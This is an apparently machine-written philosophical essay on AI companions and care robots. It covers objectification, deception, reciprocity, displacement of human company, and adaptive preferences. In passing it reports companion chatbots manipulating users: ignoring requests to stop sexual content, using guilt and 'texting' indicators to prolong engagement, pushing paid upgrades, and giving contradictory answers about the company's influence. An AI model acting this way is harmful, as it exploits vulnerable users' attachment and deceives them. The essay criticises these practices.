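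| Feature | Treating a person as | What it could look like in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | A tool for one's own purposes | Designers judge every feature by the minutes it adds |
| Denial of autonomy | Unable to decide for himself | The app overrides the time limit he set |
| Inertness | Passive, with no agency | The app sets every topic and never asks what he came for |
| Fungibility | Interchangeable with others | Staff look only at total minutes, never at who is spending them |
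| Violability | Something one may break into | The companion presses him for sexual secrets after he has declined |
| Ownership | Something one may buy or sell | The company sells his intimate conversations |
| Denial of subjectivity | Something whose feelings do not count | Staff learn that the companion's reproaches distress him, and keep them |

The list covers things that questions about consent can miss, such as indifference to his distress. But the presence of a feature does not prove that someone was wronged. Nussbaum gives the example of using a lover's stomach as a pillow, which is harmless if the lover does not mind and the two otherwise treat each other as people. Fungibility is common in trade, since a baker need not care who buys the bread. Instrumentality, which worried Nussbaum most, deserves more weight, especially when the company also disregards what the user feels.

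In *Missing the human in AI*, Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) describe using the free version of Replika for about two weeks in September 2023, each keeping a diary. One asked for a friendly selfie and received a blurred romantic one, with an offer to upgrade. The same author was not enjoying the app but stayed on it for half an hour after promising to come down to dinner, and blamed much of the time spent on it on the indicator that showed Replika "texting". The authors also could not learn the company's purpose by asking the chatbot. It confirmed that it was built to maximise engagement and used mechanisms from the gambling industry, but in other replies it denied that the company had any influence on its conversations. Nothing in the chat showed which of these answers was true.

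Replika's history also shows why leaving can be hard. In February 2023 the company removed the app's intimate features, and some users grieved. The next month it restored the features for people who had joined before the change. A user with that kind of attachment loses a lot by leaving, and the company can remove or restore the features the user is attached to.

The three academics who kept the diaries were looking for problems, and Replika made its money from subscriptions rather than from time spent in the app. The diaries are good evidence that the app pushed users to pay, but not of what its designers intended. To establish intent, an evaluator would need the company's records of what it tested and why it kept the features it did.

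### A care home full of happy residents

In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) imagines a home where the technology works and the residents seem happy. Machines staff the whole building, and no outsider has entered it for five years. The beds turn the residents over, the wheelchairs steer themselves to the dining hall, and a machine like a cross between an octopus and a car wash bathes people carefully. Medical staff in an Indian call centre work through one robot, and relatives "visit" through another. The place is full of laughter because the residents chat with robot companions.

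Sparrow thinks this would be a dystopia. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The residents are happy, perhaps happier than they would be with overworked human staff.
2. Happiness is not the measure of a good life. It would be a bad way of caring for people to strap them to their beds and keep them in ecstasy on morphine.
3. Getting what one wants is not the measure either. Some desires are trivial, such as the desire for a large collection of bottle tops, and people in miserable conditions learn to want less.
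4. So some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.
5. Any plausible list of these things includes recognition and respect.
6. Machines can give neither, because they have no inner life and do not share our vulnerability.
7. So the residents are worse off for having only robots to look after them, even if they never notice.

Sparrow uses "recognition" to mean social relations in which others acknowledge us as the particular people we are and as valued members of a community. Insulting someone denies them this recognition. Sparrow uses "respect" to mean relations in which our ends count as much as other people's, which an assault denies its victim.

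A hedonist will reject step 2. A desire theorist can accept much of the conclusion without an objective list, because most people want somebody to know and value them, and robots cannot do that. But Sparrow also claims that recognition improves the life of someone with severe dementia whether or not she is aware of it. If she no longer wants recognition, he needs the objective list to support that claim.

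He does not need it for everything he says about respect. He counts respect as part of welfare, but he also says that a lack of respect denies a person's moral worth whether or not she finds out. So one can say that the people who run the home do wrong even if they reduce no one's welfare.

Even if robots cannot give recognition, residents may still get it from people. In Sparrow's story, relatives talk to residents through the telepresence robot, and residents could make friends with each other at dinner. The robots reduce the recognition residents receive only if they replace people who were giving it, and Sparrow concedes that human staff under pressure are sometimes curt or rude. Some people would also rather have a robot wash them. On Killmister's account, the robot may protect their dignity by sparing them embarrassment, while on Sparrow's it deprives them of a little human contact.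 A report that a bathing robot "affects dignity" is therefore incomplete unless it states whether the robot helps or harms.

Sparrow's prediction that robots will replace people rests on economics, not on a theory of welfare. He expects providers to buy robots when robots cost less than staff, and he writes that for-profit homes in Australia have a record of cutting services to the legal minimum. The usual argument for funding care robots is that there will soon be too few workers for the number of old people, and robots can solve that problem only by doing carers' jobs. But if there is such a shortage, some of the robots will fill posts that would otherwise have stayed empty. A home's staffing records from before and after the robots arrived would help to show whether they replaced staff or filled empty posts.

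Residents might choose robot care. Sparrow considers this the best argument for it and gives three replies. First, people sometimes choose what leaves them worse off, though applying this to a contented resident again assumes an objective-list theory of welfare. Second, people choose from what is on offer, and if governments pay for robots instead of better wages for carers, the alternative may be to go without help. Third, engineers, officials and companies will have already decided what the robots let an old person do, and isolated old people will probably have had little say. The last two replies concern how others treated the residents before they chose, so a hedonist about welfare could accept both. Both replies are much weaker if the residents had a decent human alternative and helped to design the system.

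### Can a user fail to respect herself?

Van der Rijt and colleagues argue that people can offend their own dignity in how they use chatbots. They start from Darwall's view that recognition must be mutual. If you accept that someone may make claims on you, you normally assume that you may make claims on them. If you grant that authority to something that cannot grant it to you, you place yourself below it. Chatbots cannot grant it because they lack the moral attitudes it requires. So people who treat a chatbot as a partner demean themselves and fail in a duty of self-respect.

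Van der Rijt and colleagues give the example of Incitatus, the horse that, according to legend, the emperor Caligula wanted to make consul. Having to heed a horse's opinions would have humiliated the senators. Unlike a horse, a chatbot produces apologies and advice that invite people to respond as they would to a person. On this view, asking a chatbot for a weather forecast is harmless because it is a command to a tool. Asking it to rearrange your week so that you do not neglect your family is riskier because it credits the chatbot with judgement about what counts as neglect. Companion chatbots are the worst case. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that companions may relieve loneliness, but they do not think this answers the objection. They argue that putting your interests above your dignity is itself a typical failure of self-respect, so a user's satisfaction does not answer the objection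 either.

But many users know what a chatbot is and play along. A woman who says goodnight to her companion might be pretending, like an actor who kneels to a stage king without becoming his subject. Van der Rijt and colleagues agree that thanking a toaster is harmless make-believe, and that many companion users are probably pretending too. They reply that companies do not always present companions as a game, and that even savvy users may sometimes slip into the illusion. Both points may be true, but neither is an objection to what a user does if she never slips into the illusion.

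If they replied that the behaviour is demeaning whatever she believes, they would have to say the same of thanking the toaster. They also hold that recognition has value only when it is genuine. If so, it is hard to see how pretending to recognise the chatbot's authority could amount to submitting to it.

One-sided attention also seems unlikely to amount to submission. A mother is not demeaned when she talks to a newborn who cannot recognise her moral standing, nor is a reader who takes advice from a book. In van der Rijt and colleagues' more convincing examples, people yield to someone or something, like the pet owner who gives up saving for retirement to buy luxury food and toys for the animals. This does seem to happen with companion chatbots. Monti and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Reddit threads which found that some Replika users put what they took to be the chatbot's needs before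 their own.

An evaluator could therefore ask what a user does when playing along would mean giving something up. A user whose companion tells her it will be sad without her is playing if she goes out with her friends anyway, but she is closer to the senators if she stays at home because she feels she owes it to the companion.

The argument is stronger against companies that leave people no choice. A passenger who wants to complain about a cancelled train but can reach only a chatbot has to plead her case to something that cannot acknowledge a wrong. The railway has treated her badly, but it would be odd to accuse her of lacking self-respect.

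### From anthropomorphism to dehumanization

Monti and colleagues blame the service rather than the user. They argue that Replika dehumanizes people by inviting them to confide in, and care for, something that has no needs and cannot care back. The user offers sincerity and gets an imitation of it, which the company charges for. The authors knew this, yet one felt sorry enough for the muddled, apologetic chatbot to buy its avatar a pair of jeans, and another had to resist writing "she." This supports van der Rijt and colleagues' suspicion that even informed users slip into treating a chatbot as a person. But people also feel sorry for film characters without losing any dignity. It is more serious if the company exploits the feeling to sell clothes for avatars, and an evaluator can test for that by asking whether users could consent to this way of selling.

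Monti and colleagues also worry that people who get used to companions will come to treat each other as less than human. They cite research by Shin and Kim (2020), in which people more inclined to see machines as human also appeared more prone to dehumanize other people. This correlation does not show that companions cause people to dehumanize others. Monti and colleagues themselves note that lonely people are more likely to anthropomorphize, and loneliness might also make them think less of others. To test whether companions are the cause, researchers would have to follow users over time or assign companions at random. If companions do have this effect, it harms the people around the user, and the user's own satisfaction does not justify that harm.

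They use "dehumanization" most literally for the removal of human beings from care. They think better of systems that connect people, such as Wysa, a mental-health chatbot that offers access to human therapists. Whether such a chatbot dehumanizes care therefore depends partly on how a clinic deploys it. The clinic could use it to bring more patients to its therapists or to replace them.

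## What is lost when a machine keeps someone company in place of a person?

When a clinic replaces a therapist with a chatbot, or a son stops visiting because his mother has a robot, critics object to substituted presence, meaning that a machine provides company a person would otherwise have given. They often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that the user believes something false about the machine, such as that it misses her. The second is that the relationship is not reciprocal, because the machine cannot care about her or give anything up for her. The third is that she sees less of other people.

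Any of these can be true without the others. A woman may lose her Sunday visits even though she understands that her robot feels nothing, while another who believes that hers adores her may still have plenty of visitors every weekend. The computer scientists Amanda and Noel Sharkey therefore list deception and reduced human contact as separate concerns in *Granny and the robots*, their survey of the ethics of robots in elder care.

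### What the user believes

In their influential paper *In the hands of machines?*, Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) accept that people may feel loved by robots and be happier for it, but object that this happiness usually depends on a false belief. People feel cared for because they believe, consciously or not, that the robot is fond of them or pleased to see them.

Sparrow and Sparrow think the mistake is bad for two reasons. People have a duty to see the world as it is, so mistaking an expensive toy for a friend is a minor moral failing. More importantly, most of us want to be loved, not merely to believe that we are. A robot that produces only the belief does not give the woman what she wants, and they conclude that it harms her. They add that anyone who sets out to deceive her this way is manipulating her, even if the aim is to make her happy.

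The duty to see the world as it is seems a poor reason to object to the robot, since it implies that a lonely woman of 84 is at fault. The argument from desire is better, but it proves less than Sparrow and Sparrow say. The robot does not love her, but it would not have loved her if they had never met. Believing that it does leaves her worse off only if she loses something as a result, for instance because she stops looking for people who might really care about her.

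Sparrow and Sparrow also assume that people without illusions get little from a robot. They compare the pleasure to having an interesting view from a window, and they wrote in 2006 that no existing robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. That judgement no longer holds for chatbots. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) reports a survey of 204 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT, and interviews with 30. The chatbots appealed to them partly for their humanlike qualities and partly for qualities that people lack, so these users had not mistaken the chatbots for people.

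A user who is mistaken about a machine has not necessarily been deceived by anyone, but Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that deception needs no intention. Birds avoid the viceroy butterfly because it looks like the monarch, which they recognise as inedible, though the viceroy does not intend to mislead them. Some care homes give people with dementia ordinary baby dolls, and some residents try to feed the doll or give up their own beds so that it can sleep, though the toymaker did not intend this. On this view, a robot deceives someone if its looks and behaviour lead her to think that it cares about her, whatever its makers intended, and they share the responsibility if they should have foreseen harm.

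According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Tom Sorell and Heather Draper hold that deception requires someone to create a false belief on purpose, and that in robotics it is wrong only when it serves the deceiver's interests. Paro, a furry robot seal used in therapy for older people, can comfort them without anybody intending them to think it is a real seal. Sorell and Draper's earlier paper, *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014), describes how such comfort might work. A child alone with a bed will probably feel alone, but a child who also has a familiar cuddly toy probably will not, even if years of handling have reduced the toy to a lump of cloth. They call this effect "presence", and it does not seem to require believing that the toy is alive.

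The dispute about intention is partly about the meaning of "deception". A user who wrongly thinks that something loves her may lose just as much whether or not a designer intended her to think so. Intention matters more when the complaint is that a company wronged her. The Sharkeys and the Sparrows disagree more substantially about false beliefs that do no further damage. Sharkey and Sharkey think deception by robots is wrong when it has harmful effects, such as leading a user to neglect other people or to confide in a device that passes on her secrets. Sparrow and Sparrow would object even to a comforting false belief that had no such effects, whereas the Sharkeys would not.

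In *Care robots and the future of ICT-mediated elderly care* (2015), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh doubts that deception is the main problem. He argues that good care for people with cognitive impairments sometimes involves a little deception, and that people who grew up with the internet will not experience robots as a fake world separate from the real one. He also argues that what a robot is depends partly on what people do with it, so a robot that plays a part in someone's care is already more than a machine.

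The point about small doses is reasonable, but it applies only to people who can no longer judge for themselves. The other two points do not address Sparrow and Sparrow's objection, which is to the belief that the robot cares. Someone who has used computers since childhood can hold that belief as easily as her grandmother can, and if the belief is false, using the robot in a caring way does not make it true.

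### Knowing it is a machine and responding anyway

Some users know they are talking to software and are only playing. In a thesis on friendship with robots, Hornsby distinguishes them from users who really believe a robot is their friend and are therefore deluded.

Other users are not exactly playing, because they respond to the companion whether they want to or not. In 2008 the philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the word "alief" for an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes. Someone on a glass floor above a canyon may tremble even though they know it will hold. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) applies the idea to AI companions. People tend strongly to treat anything that responds socially as if it had thoughts and feelings, so a user can know that a companion has none and still react when it seems sad.

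Sparrow and Sparrow count unconscious reactions to a robot among the delusions they object to. That seems too broad, because the person on the glass floor is not mistaken about the floor. Telling someone the facts should correct a false belief, but it may not change an alief. Matthias Scheutz suggested in 2011 that the law might require robots to remind people continually that they are machines. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would prevent attachment, and they are probably right if the attachment rests on alief.

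An alief can still harm a user, for instance if she stays at home out of guilt towards a robot that she knows cannot be lonely. An evaluator would then have no false belief to correct.

### Can a machine give anything back?

In *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?* (2025), Symons and Sanwoolu argue that something would be missing even if personalised chatbots ended loneliness and nobody was mistaken about anything. They imagine a near future in which this has happened, public health has improved, and people say they are satisfied and choose the chatbots' company over each other's.

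They begin by setting aside benefits that could come from elsewhere, such as the feeling of belonging, which a pill might one day produce. They think close relationships also consist partly of obligations to particular people. If your daughter forgets her lunch, you may take it to her at school without sharing it among the other children who have none. She could reasonably feel neglected if you did share it, and a parent who never favoured her own child would hardly be a parent to her. Philosophers call such obligations agent-relative because they depend on who you are to the other person.

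Symons and Sanwoolu also think that love is valuable partly because human attention is limited. In the film *Her*, Theodore, a lonely writer, falls in love with Samantha, an AI operating system, and is shaken to learn that it is talking to thousands of other people at the same time. A person who loves you gives you hours she could have given to someone else, whereas Samantha gives up nothing by talking to Theodore, even if it says exactly what a devoted partner would say.

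An engineer could try to build the limits in by making a companion that serves only a few users, forgets things, or has a fixed lifespan. Symons and Sanwoolu reply that this would not be enough, because a friend or parent must also judge when a particular person's claim outweighs what she owes to everyone else. A mother, for example, may badly want her son to get into a good university and still refuse to bribe the admissions office. They argue that current AI cannot make such judgements because developers train it by optimising a single number, so it has to put every consideration on one scale. People can weigh different kinds of value without doing this.

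This last step is weak because a system trained on a single number need not be limited to one kind of consideration. Natural selection favoured only reproductive success, yet it produced people who care about many things. A chatbot can already weigh the son's interests against fairness to other applicants, although it may not care about either.

The point about sacrifice does not depend on that step, but it needs refinement. A retired grandmother with empty days gives up little when she plays with her grandson, but her love is worth no less for that. What matters is probably that she would give things up if he needed her to. A companion app that serves all its users at once never has to choose between them.

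Danaher (2019), in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, argues that robots can plausibly be friends even in the fullest sense, in which friends value each other for their characters. Aristotle ranked this kind of friendship above friendships of pleasure or usefulness. In a 2017 post for the IEET, a technology think tank, Danaher listed the usual conditions for it: the friends must wish each other well, be what they seem, stand on a roughly equal footing and share many parts of their lives.

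Danaher thinks behaviour can show that robots meet the first two conditions, even though they seem to fail them. In *Ethical Behaviourism and the Moral Risks of Human-Robot Relationships* (2021), he argues that behaviour is sufficient evidence of a relationship's moral status. You can't see inside a friend's head, so you trust her affection because of how she treats you. If a robot treated you the same way, it would be arbitrary to demand more evidence. On this view, Symons and Sanwoolu cannot stipulate that chatbots behave just as people do and then say that something is missing.

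But whether kind behaviour is good evidence of affection depends on what else we know. If you learned that your oldest friend was an actor paid to befriend you, her kindness would no longer be good evidence that she liked you. Similarly, when a company trains a companion to sound affectionate, the training can explain its affectionate words without any affection. Danaher could reply that accepting payment is also behaviour, and that enough behaviour would expose any fake. If so, one user's conversations with an app are much too small a sample, and an evaluator would have to look at how the company built and runs the app.

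Critics disagree about what a machine lacks. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* lists consciousness, personhood, sentiment, intention and the capacity to bestow meaning as candidates. The answer would matter a great deal if future systems had feelings. Sparrow and Sparrow concede that replacing human relationships with robot ones would presumably not be wrong if robots could really love, though they think such robots are highly unlikely. Symons and Sanwoolu's argument from limited attention would still count against a system that felt something for thousands of people at once.

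Danaher also argues, more modestly, that robots that cannot be full friends may still play other friendly roles and complement human friendships. Sorell and Draper describe one such role, the paid companion whom a single person in England around 1800 might employ. She lived in the house, listened to confidences and seldom had her own wishes considered. Her employer could enjoy her company without mistaking her for a friend. Lott and Hasselberger (2025) quote a Replika user who has friends and family and says that the companion fills "some too quiet corners" of everyday life. Replika's maker chose that testimonial for its website, so it isn't evidence of how common such users are, but it describes a use that isn't obviously wrong under any of the three claims.

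Symons and Sanwoolu could accept this too, since they write that socially isolated people will probably be better off with artificial companions if the obstacles to human company cannot be overcome. They identify something that a machine cannot give, but a person who was not going to get it from anyone else does not lose it by talking to a machine.

### Company compared with what?

A robot can displace human company without pretending to be company. Sparrow and Sparrow point out that many frail old people have regular contact only with those who wash them, feed them or clean their rooms. They cite Australian figures from 1999 showing that older people living alone spent an average of more than 79 percent of their waking time by themselves. A robot vacuum cleaner deceives nobody, but if it replaces the cleaner, it may also take away an old person's best conversation of the week. That person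 loses the chance to tell someone that the chair belongs by the window and be listened to.

An evaluator who wants to know what a machine has displaced must compare the company a person has now with the company she would have had without it. Comparing it with the company she had before the machine came can mislead. Suppose a woman had eight hours of visits a week before she got a robot and has five hours a year later. If some of her friends have died and she would have had only five hours anyway, the robot has displaced no visits. If she would have had seven hours, it has displaced two. If she would have had four, but a neighbour's children now drop in to play with the robot, it has added one. Something like this does seem to happen, since Coeckelbergh cites research in which people came together to talk about the robot Paro. He thinks evaluators should ask whether a robot engages people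 with each other or isolates them, and worry less about deception.

Sharkey and Sharkey warn that relatives and carers may come to think that a robot is meeting an old person's social needs, and so spend less time with her. She may lose human company because of their false belief, even if she has no illusions about the robot herself.

If an old person would otherwise have had no company, a robot displaces nobody, but someone may still be responsible for that. Sparrow and Sparrow object to asking old people whether they would prefer a robot carer to no carer, because the real alternatives include human care that is more expensive or provided for shorter periods. Sorell and Draper suggest regular video calls, which are cheap and connect old people to actual people. Suppose a council closes a lunch club and a year later gives its former members robots. The robots displace nobody, but the former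 members can still complain that the council paid for robots rather than reopening the club.

Less company is not always a loss, either. Sorell and Draper rank autonomy above social connectedness, and they think it could make sense for someone who dislikes all the available company to choose to be alone. If the woman has spent years trying to avoid a talkative neighbour, she may benefit from a robot that gives her an excuse to do so.

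### The user's picture of himself

Authenticity can concern whether a person's choices and self-image are his own, as well as whether his relationships are what they appear to be. An AI companion can affect his self-image even if he fully understands what it is and sees as many people as ever.

Leuenberger points out in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* (2026) that people learn what they are like partly from how others react. If people laugh at your jokes, you may conclude that you are funny, but a companion that laughs at every joke may lead you to that conclusion even if you aren't. Companions also tend not to respond to cruelty with enough anger or resistance, so a user who bullies one may not notice that he is being cruel. A companion also has only the user's account of events. If he says that a quarrel was his brother's fault, it cannot ask the brother. In *Who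 Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), the article behind that post, Leuenberger adds the risk that what users believe will conflict with what they experience, much as belief can conflict with alief.

Leuenberger also describes benefits. It can be easier to tell an embarrassing or repetitive story to something that does not judge, and telling it may prompt reflection, as a diary does. Users can also try out sides of themselves they are not ready to show anyone. A man who is unsure whether he is gay might first talk about it with an AI companion. The relationship may not be what it appears to be, but it may help him live more as himself. A single score for "authenticity" would hide this difference by combining the two meanings of the word.

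These arguments concern what could happen and do not show how often it does. To look for a distorted self-image, an evaluator could ask people who know the user whether they recognise his description of himself, once before he starts using a companion and again some months later. Leuenberger suggests letting users adjust how agreeable a companion is, but those who most need contradicting may be the least likely to change the setting.

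### Selling company

Leuenberger notes that a user's friend or partner belongs to a company, which can alter it or shut it down at any time. This is central to Muldoon and Parke's argument. They describe a business model of "friendship-as-a-service" and what they call an engagement-wellbeing paradox, in which people turn to a companion to feel less lonely but the company can profit by prolonging their loneliness. The app encourages users to confide in it, which deepens their attachment, while the company alone controls how the companion behaves. Some users then turn to it instead of other people and lose practice at human relationships.

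Some of Muldoon and Parke's evidence concerns how apps turn attachment into sales. Users have reported receiving voice messages they had to pay to hear, with a note about how intimate it felt to send one. Muldoon and Parke also cite a study of Replika's Google app store reviews that identified roughly 800 reports of characters introducing sexual content users had not asked for and ignoring requests to stop.

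A company's incentive to prolong loneliness depends on how it makes money. Muldoon and Parke say that most companion services get most of their revenue from subscriptions. A subscriber who chats for ten minutes a day pays as much as one who chats for five hours, and probably costs less to serve. The company needs him to stay subscribed but has no direct reason to keep him talking for longer. Advertising would give it that reason, and Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use and could earn five times as much with advertising like that on social media. They accept that the dynamic they describe does not affect every user, so an evaluator who identifies the incentive still has to find out how it has affected the people in a particular deployment.

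The company's role also makes reciprocity harder. Friends who quarrel can make up, but Lange (2026) argues that a user and a companion cannot repair broken trust in this way, because the user is not talking to whoever broke it. If the company erases a companion's memories to save money, the companion may apologise, but it did not make the decision and cannot promise that the company won't do it again.

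### What would count as evidence for each claim?

An evaluator can test for false belief by asking a user what she thinks the machine does while she is out. If she answers in earnest that it waits for her, that supports the claim that she holds a false belief about it. A disclosure test, in which the evaluator explains how the machine works, can then show how much the mistake matters to her. If she values the companion much less afterward, she was relying on something false. The claim fails in her case if she already knew the facts and values the companion just as much after hearing them again, even if she still says goodnight to it.

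Facts about the system are more relevant to reciprocity than her mood, which is no evidence either way because Symons and Sanwoolu's argument allows her to be entirely satisfied without reciprocity. Finding that the companion gives up nothing to attend to her, or that it follows the company's instructions when they conflict with her interests, would support the claim that reciprocity is missing. Good evidence that the system had feelings and cared about her in particular would count against it, though nobody agrees on what such evidence would look like. On a desire theory, it also matters whether she wants reciprocity. An evaluator could tell her, as Theodore learned, that the same system is talking to thousands of other people, and ask whether she minds.

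To test whether a machine has displaced human company, the evaluator needs records of visits and calls from before and after it arrived, and the same records for similar people who did not get one. A larger fall in contact among those with machines supports displacement, while an equal fall, or a rise, counts against it. In a single case, it may be enough to ask the family. If the son says he comes less often because his mother has company now, that is good evidence that she has lost some of his visits because of the robot, even if she has told everyone she does not mind.

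## When should a user's satisfaction be discounted as an adaptive preference?

A mother who says she does not mind that her son has stopped visiting may mean it, but she may have stopped wanting his visits only because she no longer expected them. Philosophers call such a preference adaptive, and many think it is poor evidence of how well someone's life is going. Yet everyone adjusts what they want to what they can get, so an evaluator who ignored every adapted preference would ignore most of what people want. Evaluators therefore need a way to tell which adapted preferences deserve doubt.

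### The fox's mistake

Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, took the idea of adaptive preferences from a fable in which a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. Elster objects to how the fox's desires changed, because a blind mechanism working "behind his back" brought them into line with what he could have. A Stoic who trains himself to want only what is within reach may end up with the same desires, but he has shaped them deliberately. Elster calls this character planning and does not think it irrational.

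The book's title chapter, *Sour grapes* (reissued in 2016), uses the fable to argue against utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. They would see no loss in keeping the fox away from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he cannot have them, so his opinion cannot justify keeping them from him. A council would be making the same circular argument if it replaced old people's visitors with robots and a year later defended the decision by pointing out that the old people were content.

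Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that Elster never fully explains what makes the fox irrational. Elster thinks desires should be autonomous, much as beliefs should rest on evidence, but he defines autonomous desires only as those that did not arise in faulty ways. The fault cannot just be that a desire formed unconsciously, because people become hungry or sleepy without deciding to.

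Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences are covertly influenced, meaning that the person must be unaware of what explains the preference. If the fox saw that he disliked the grapes only because they were out of reach, he could hardly go on thinking them sour. On this account, a woman's preference is not suspect if she says she gave up hoping for visitors because hoping made her miserable, since she knows why she changed. There is more reason to worry if she says that visitors always bored her, but her old letters show that she used to look forward to Sunday visits.

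### Sen, Nussbaum and the capability approach

Amartya Sen was more concerned with what happens if governments rely on people's reports about themselves than with how people adapt. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) retells his best-known example, from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. Widows suffered more malnutrition and related illness than widowers. Yet only 2.5 percent of the widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5 percent of the widowers, so a health service that relied on these answers would have treated the men first.

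The figures show that people's reports of their health can differ from their actual health, but not why. Some widows may have been content with poor health, as Sen supposed. Others may have felt ill but thought it was not their place to say so, in which case they had not adapted.

Sen and Martha Nussbaum propose to judge how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be, such as eating well or having friends. Nussbaum adds a list of central capabilities that a government should secure for everyone, though people may decline to use them. A widow's contentment does not reduce her claim to food, but nobody may force her to eat. An evaluator who takes this approach would ask the 84-year-old woman how she likes the robot, and also whether she could have a visitor on Sunday if she wanted one.

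Nussbaum judges an adaptive preference by what the person has stopped wanting, whereas Elster looks at how the change happened. A child who stops wanting to fly like a bird is better off for adapting to reality. For Nussbaum, something is wrong when people stop wanting things that everyone has a right to. Her view therefore depends on her list of those things, which is supposed to rest on wide agreement about what a good life needs. But if someone denies that she needs an item on the list, Nussbaum may discount her view as adaptive. The agreement would then include only people who already accept the list.

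An evaluator who assesses capabilities only by counting opportunities can also miss a problem. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, points out that a person may have an opportunity but believe that she does not, or that she should not take it. The woman's niece would gladly come every week, but the woman never asks because she thinks it wrong to bother busy people.

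### Khader's definition, applied to the woman with the robot

The philosopher Serene Khader, who writes about women in poverty, offers a more exact definition. In the version that Robeyns quotes, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it under conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing.
3. We do not think she would have formed it under better conditions.

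An evaluator first has to decide which of the woman's preferences is in question. Almost any view of flourishing allows for being fond of a robot, but preferring it to all human company may be inconsistent with flourishing if basic flourishing requires having some people in one's life. If she sees her daughter on Thursdays and merely likes the robot better than the neighbours, she does not meet the first condition, so her preference is not adaptive.

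The second condition depends on her life when she came to prefer the robot. She meets it if she had been alone for most of every day since her bus route closed, but not if friends were still visiting. The third condition concerns a life she did not lead, so the best available evidence is how she felt about company when she had plenty of it, and how similar people who have plenty of it feel now.

Khader also gives a different version of the third condition, quoted in a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Under this version, a preference is adaptive if people might be persuaded to change it by examining it critically and experiencing better conditions. The two versions can classify the same preference differently. The woman might never have taken to the robot if her friends had lived, but after two years with it she might turn down any visitor. Her preference would then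 be adaptive under the first version and probably not under the second. The second is easier to test, since somebody can offer her visits.

Khader warns of three mistakes that outsiders make. They can mistake a lack of options for a state of mind, as when a woman doesn't go to the lunch club because she has no way of getting there. They can overlook a trade-off. She may be giving up her son's company to keep her house, discouraging his visits because he spends them urging her to move into a home. And they can mistake difference for deprivation when someone has liked being alone since childhood.

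### Did she want visitors all along?

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) thinks that most of the people described in this literature have not adapted their preferences. She defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another given the relevant information, with or without a craving. In her version of the fable of the fox and the grapes, the fox jumps for the grapes as soon as they come within reach, so he preferred them all along.

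Nussbaum describes a woman, Jayamma, who hauled bricks at a kiln for less pay than the men and did not complain. Nussbaum takes this as a sign of a deformed preference. Baber thinks Jayamma had correctly judged her chances of a better job and saw no point in being upset. Another of Nussbaum's subjects, Vasanti, stayed for years with a violent husband because she thought she would otherwise be homeless. When she discovered that her own family would take her in, she chose to live with them. Baber contrasts these women with the hostages in a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, who grew attached to their captors, refused help and kept defending them after being freed. The hostages' preferences really had changed, and Baber thinks such cases are rare.

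If she is right, an evaluator can criticise a deployment without a list of objective goods. The woman with the robot has stopped longing for visitors, but if she would accept a weekly visit, she has that disposition now, and her present life does not satisfy it.

On Baber's account, however, the critic has no grounds for discounting the woman's satisfaction if she would refuse visits even if fully informed about them. It is also unclear how much "relevant information" includes. If someone accepts a visitor only after three months of getting to know him, her behaviour doesn't show whether she wanted visits all along or came to want them.

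Other philosophers deny that adapting one's preferences is usually irrational. A runner with a ruined knee may take up gardening and come to love it. She knows why she started and is glad that she did. On one view, an adapted preference deserves full weight if the person still approves of it after considering how she came to have it. This seems right for the gardener, but the rule is unreliable because whatever shaped the preference can also shape the person's approval of it. Colburn cites Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to obey her husband, who does not want to wash the dishes and disapproves of herself for not wanting to. Her disapproval comes from that upbringing, so it deserves less weight than her reluctance.

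A more radical objection is that adaptation never explains why a preference is troubling. The gardener and a neglected old woman have both adjusted to what they could get. If only the old woman's case is troubling, the reason must be the neglect, a false belief, or the loss of something valuable, rather than the adaptation they share.

Adaptation still matters as evidence, though. It explains how a person can sincerely report that she is content when something important is missing.

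Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that, on all the main theories of welfare, the same preference can be bad for a person from one point in her life and good for her from another. At 82, before the robot came, the woman might have been better off keeping up with her remaining friends. At 84, after two years that changed what she cares about, the robot's company may be better for her than theirs. If so, taking the robot away would harm her, but it would still be a mistake to introduce the next 82-year-old to one in the same way.

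### People who know their own lives

Many disabled people say that they like their lives as they are. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that Nussbaum's approach cannot take them at their word. As Barnes reads it, a physical disability is the lack of a basic good such as bodily health, so a disabled life cannot be as good as a similar life without the disability. Anyone who prefers the disabled life must therefore have adapted to misfortune. On that reasoning, nothing a disabled person says could support her own view of her life, because speaking of it more warmly would only show that she had adapted better.

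*What are Adaptive Preferences?* accepts much of this criticism of Nussbaum but argues that "adaptive" has two meanings. An adaptive preference may be a poor guide to what is good for the person, or a poor guide to what society owes her. A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat may be doing what she has most reason to do, especially if they will look after her later. But her willingness to go hungry is no reason for society to spend less on her health than on a widower's.

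A man who is paralysed from the neck down may say that he would rather have a robot wash him than a stranger. His preference is good evidence of what suits him, because strangers have probably washed him hundreds of times and he knows what it is like. An evaluator who can wash himself might mistake this preference for resignation to a shortage of carers. Still, the man's preference does not entitle the council to stop paying for human carers.

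In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo (2021) argues that neither the usual autonomy-based account of adaptive preferences nor the usual well-being-based one supports a blanket claim that adaptation distorts disabled people's judgements of their own lives. The same should apply to old or lonely people who like a machine, since belonging to such a group is not evidence that a particular person has adapted.

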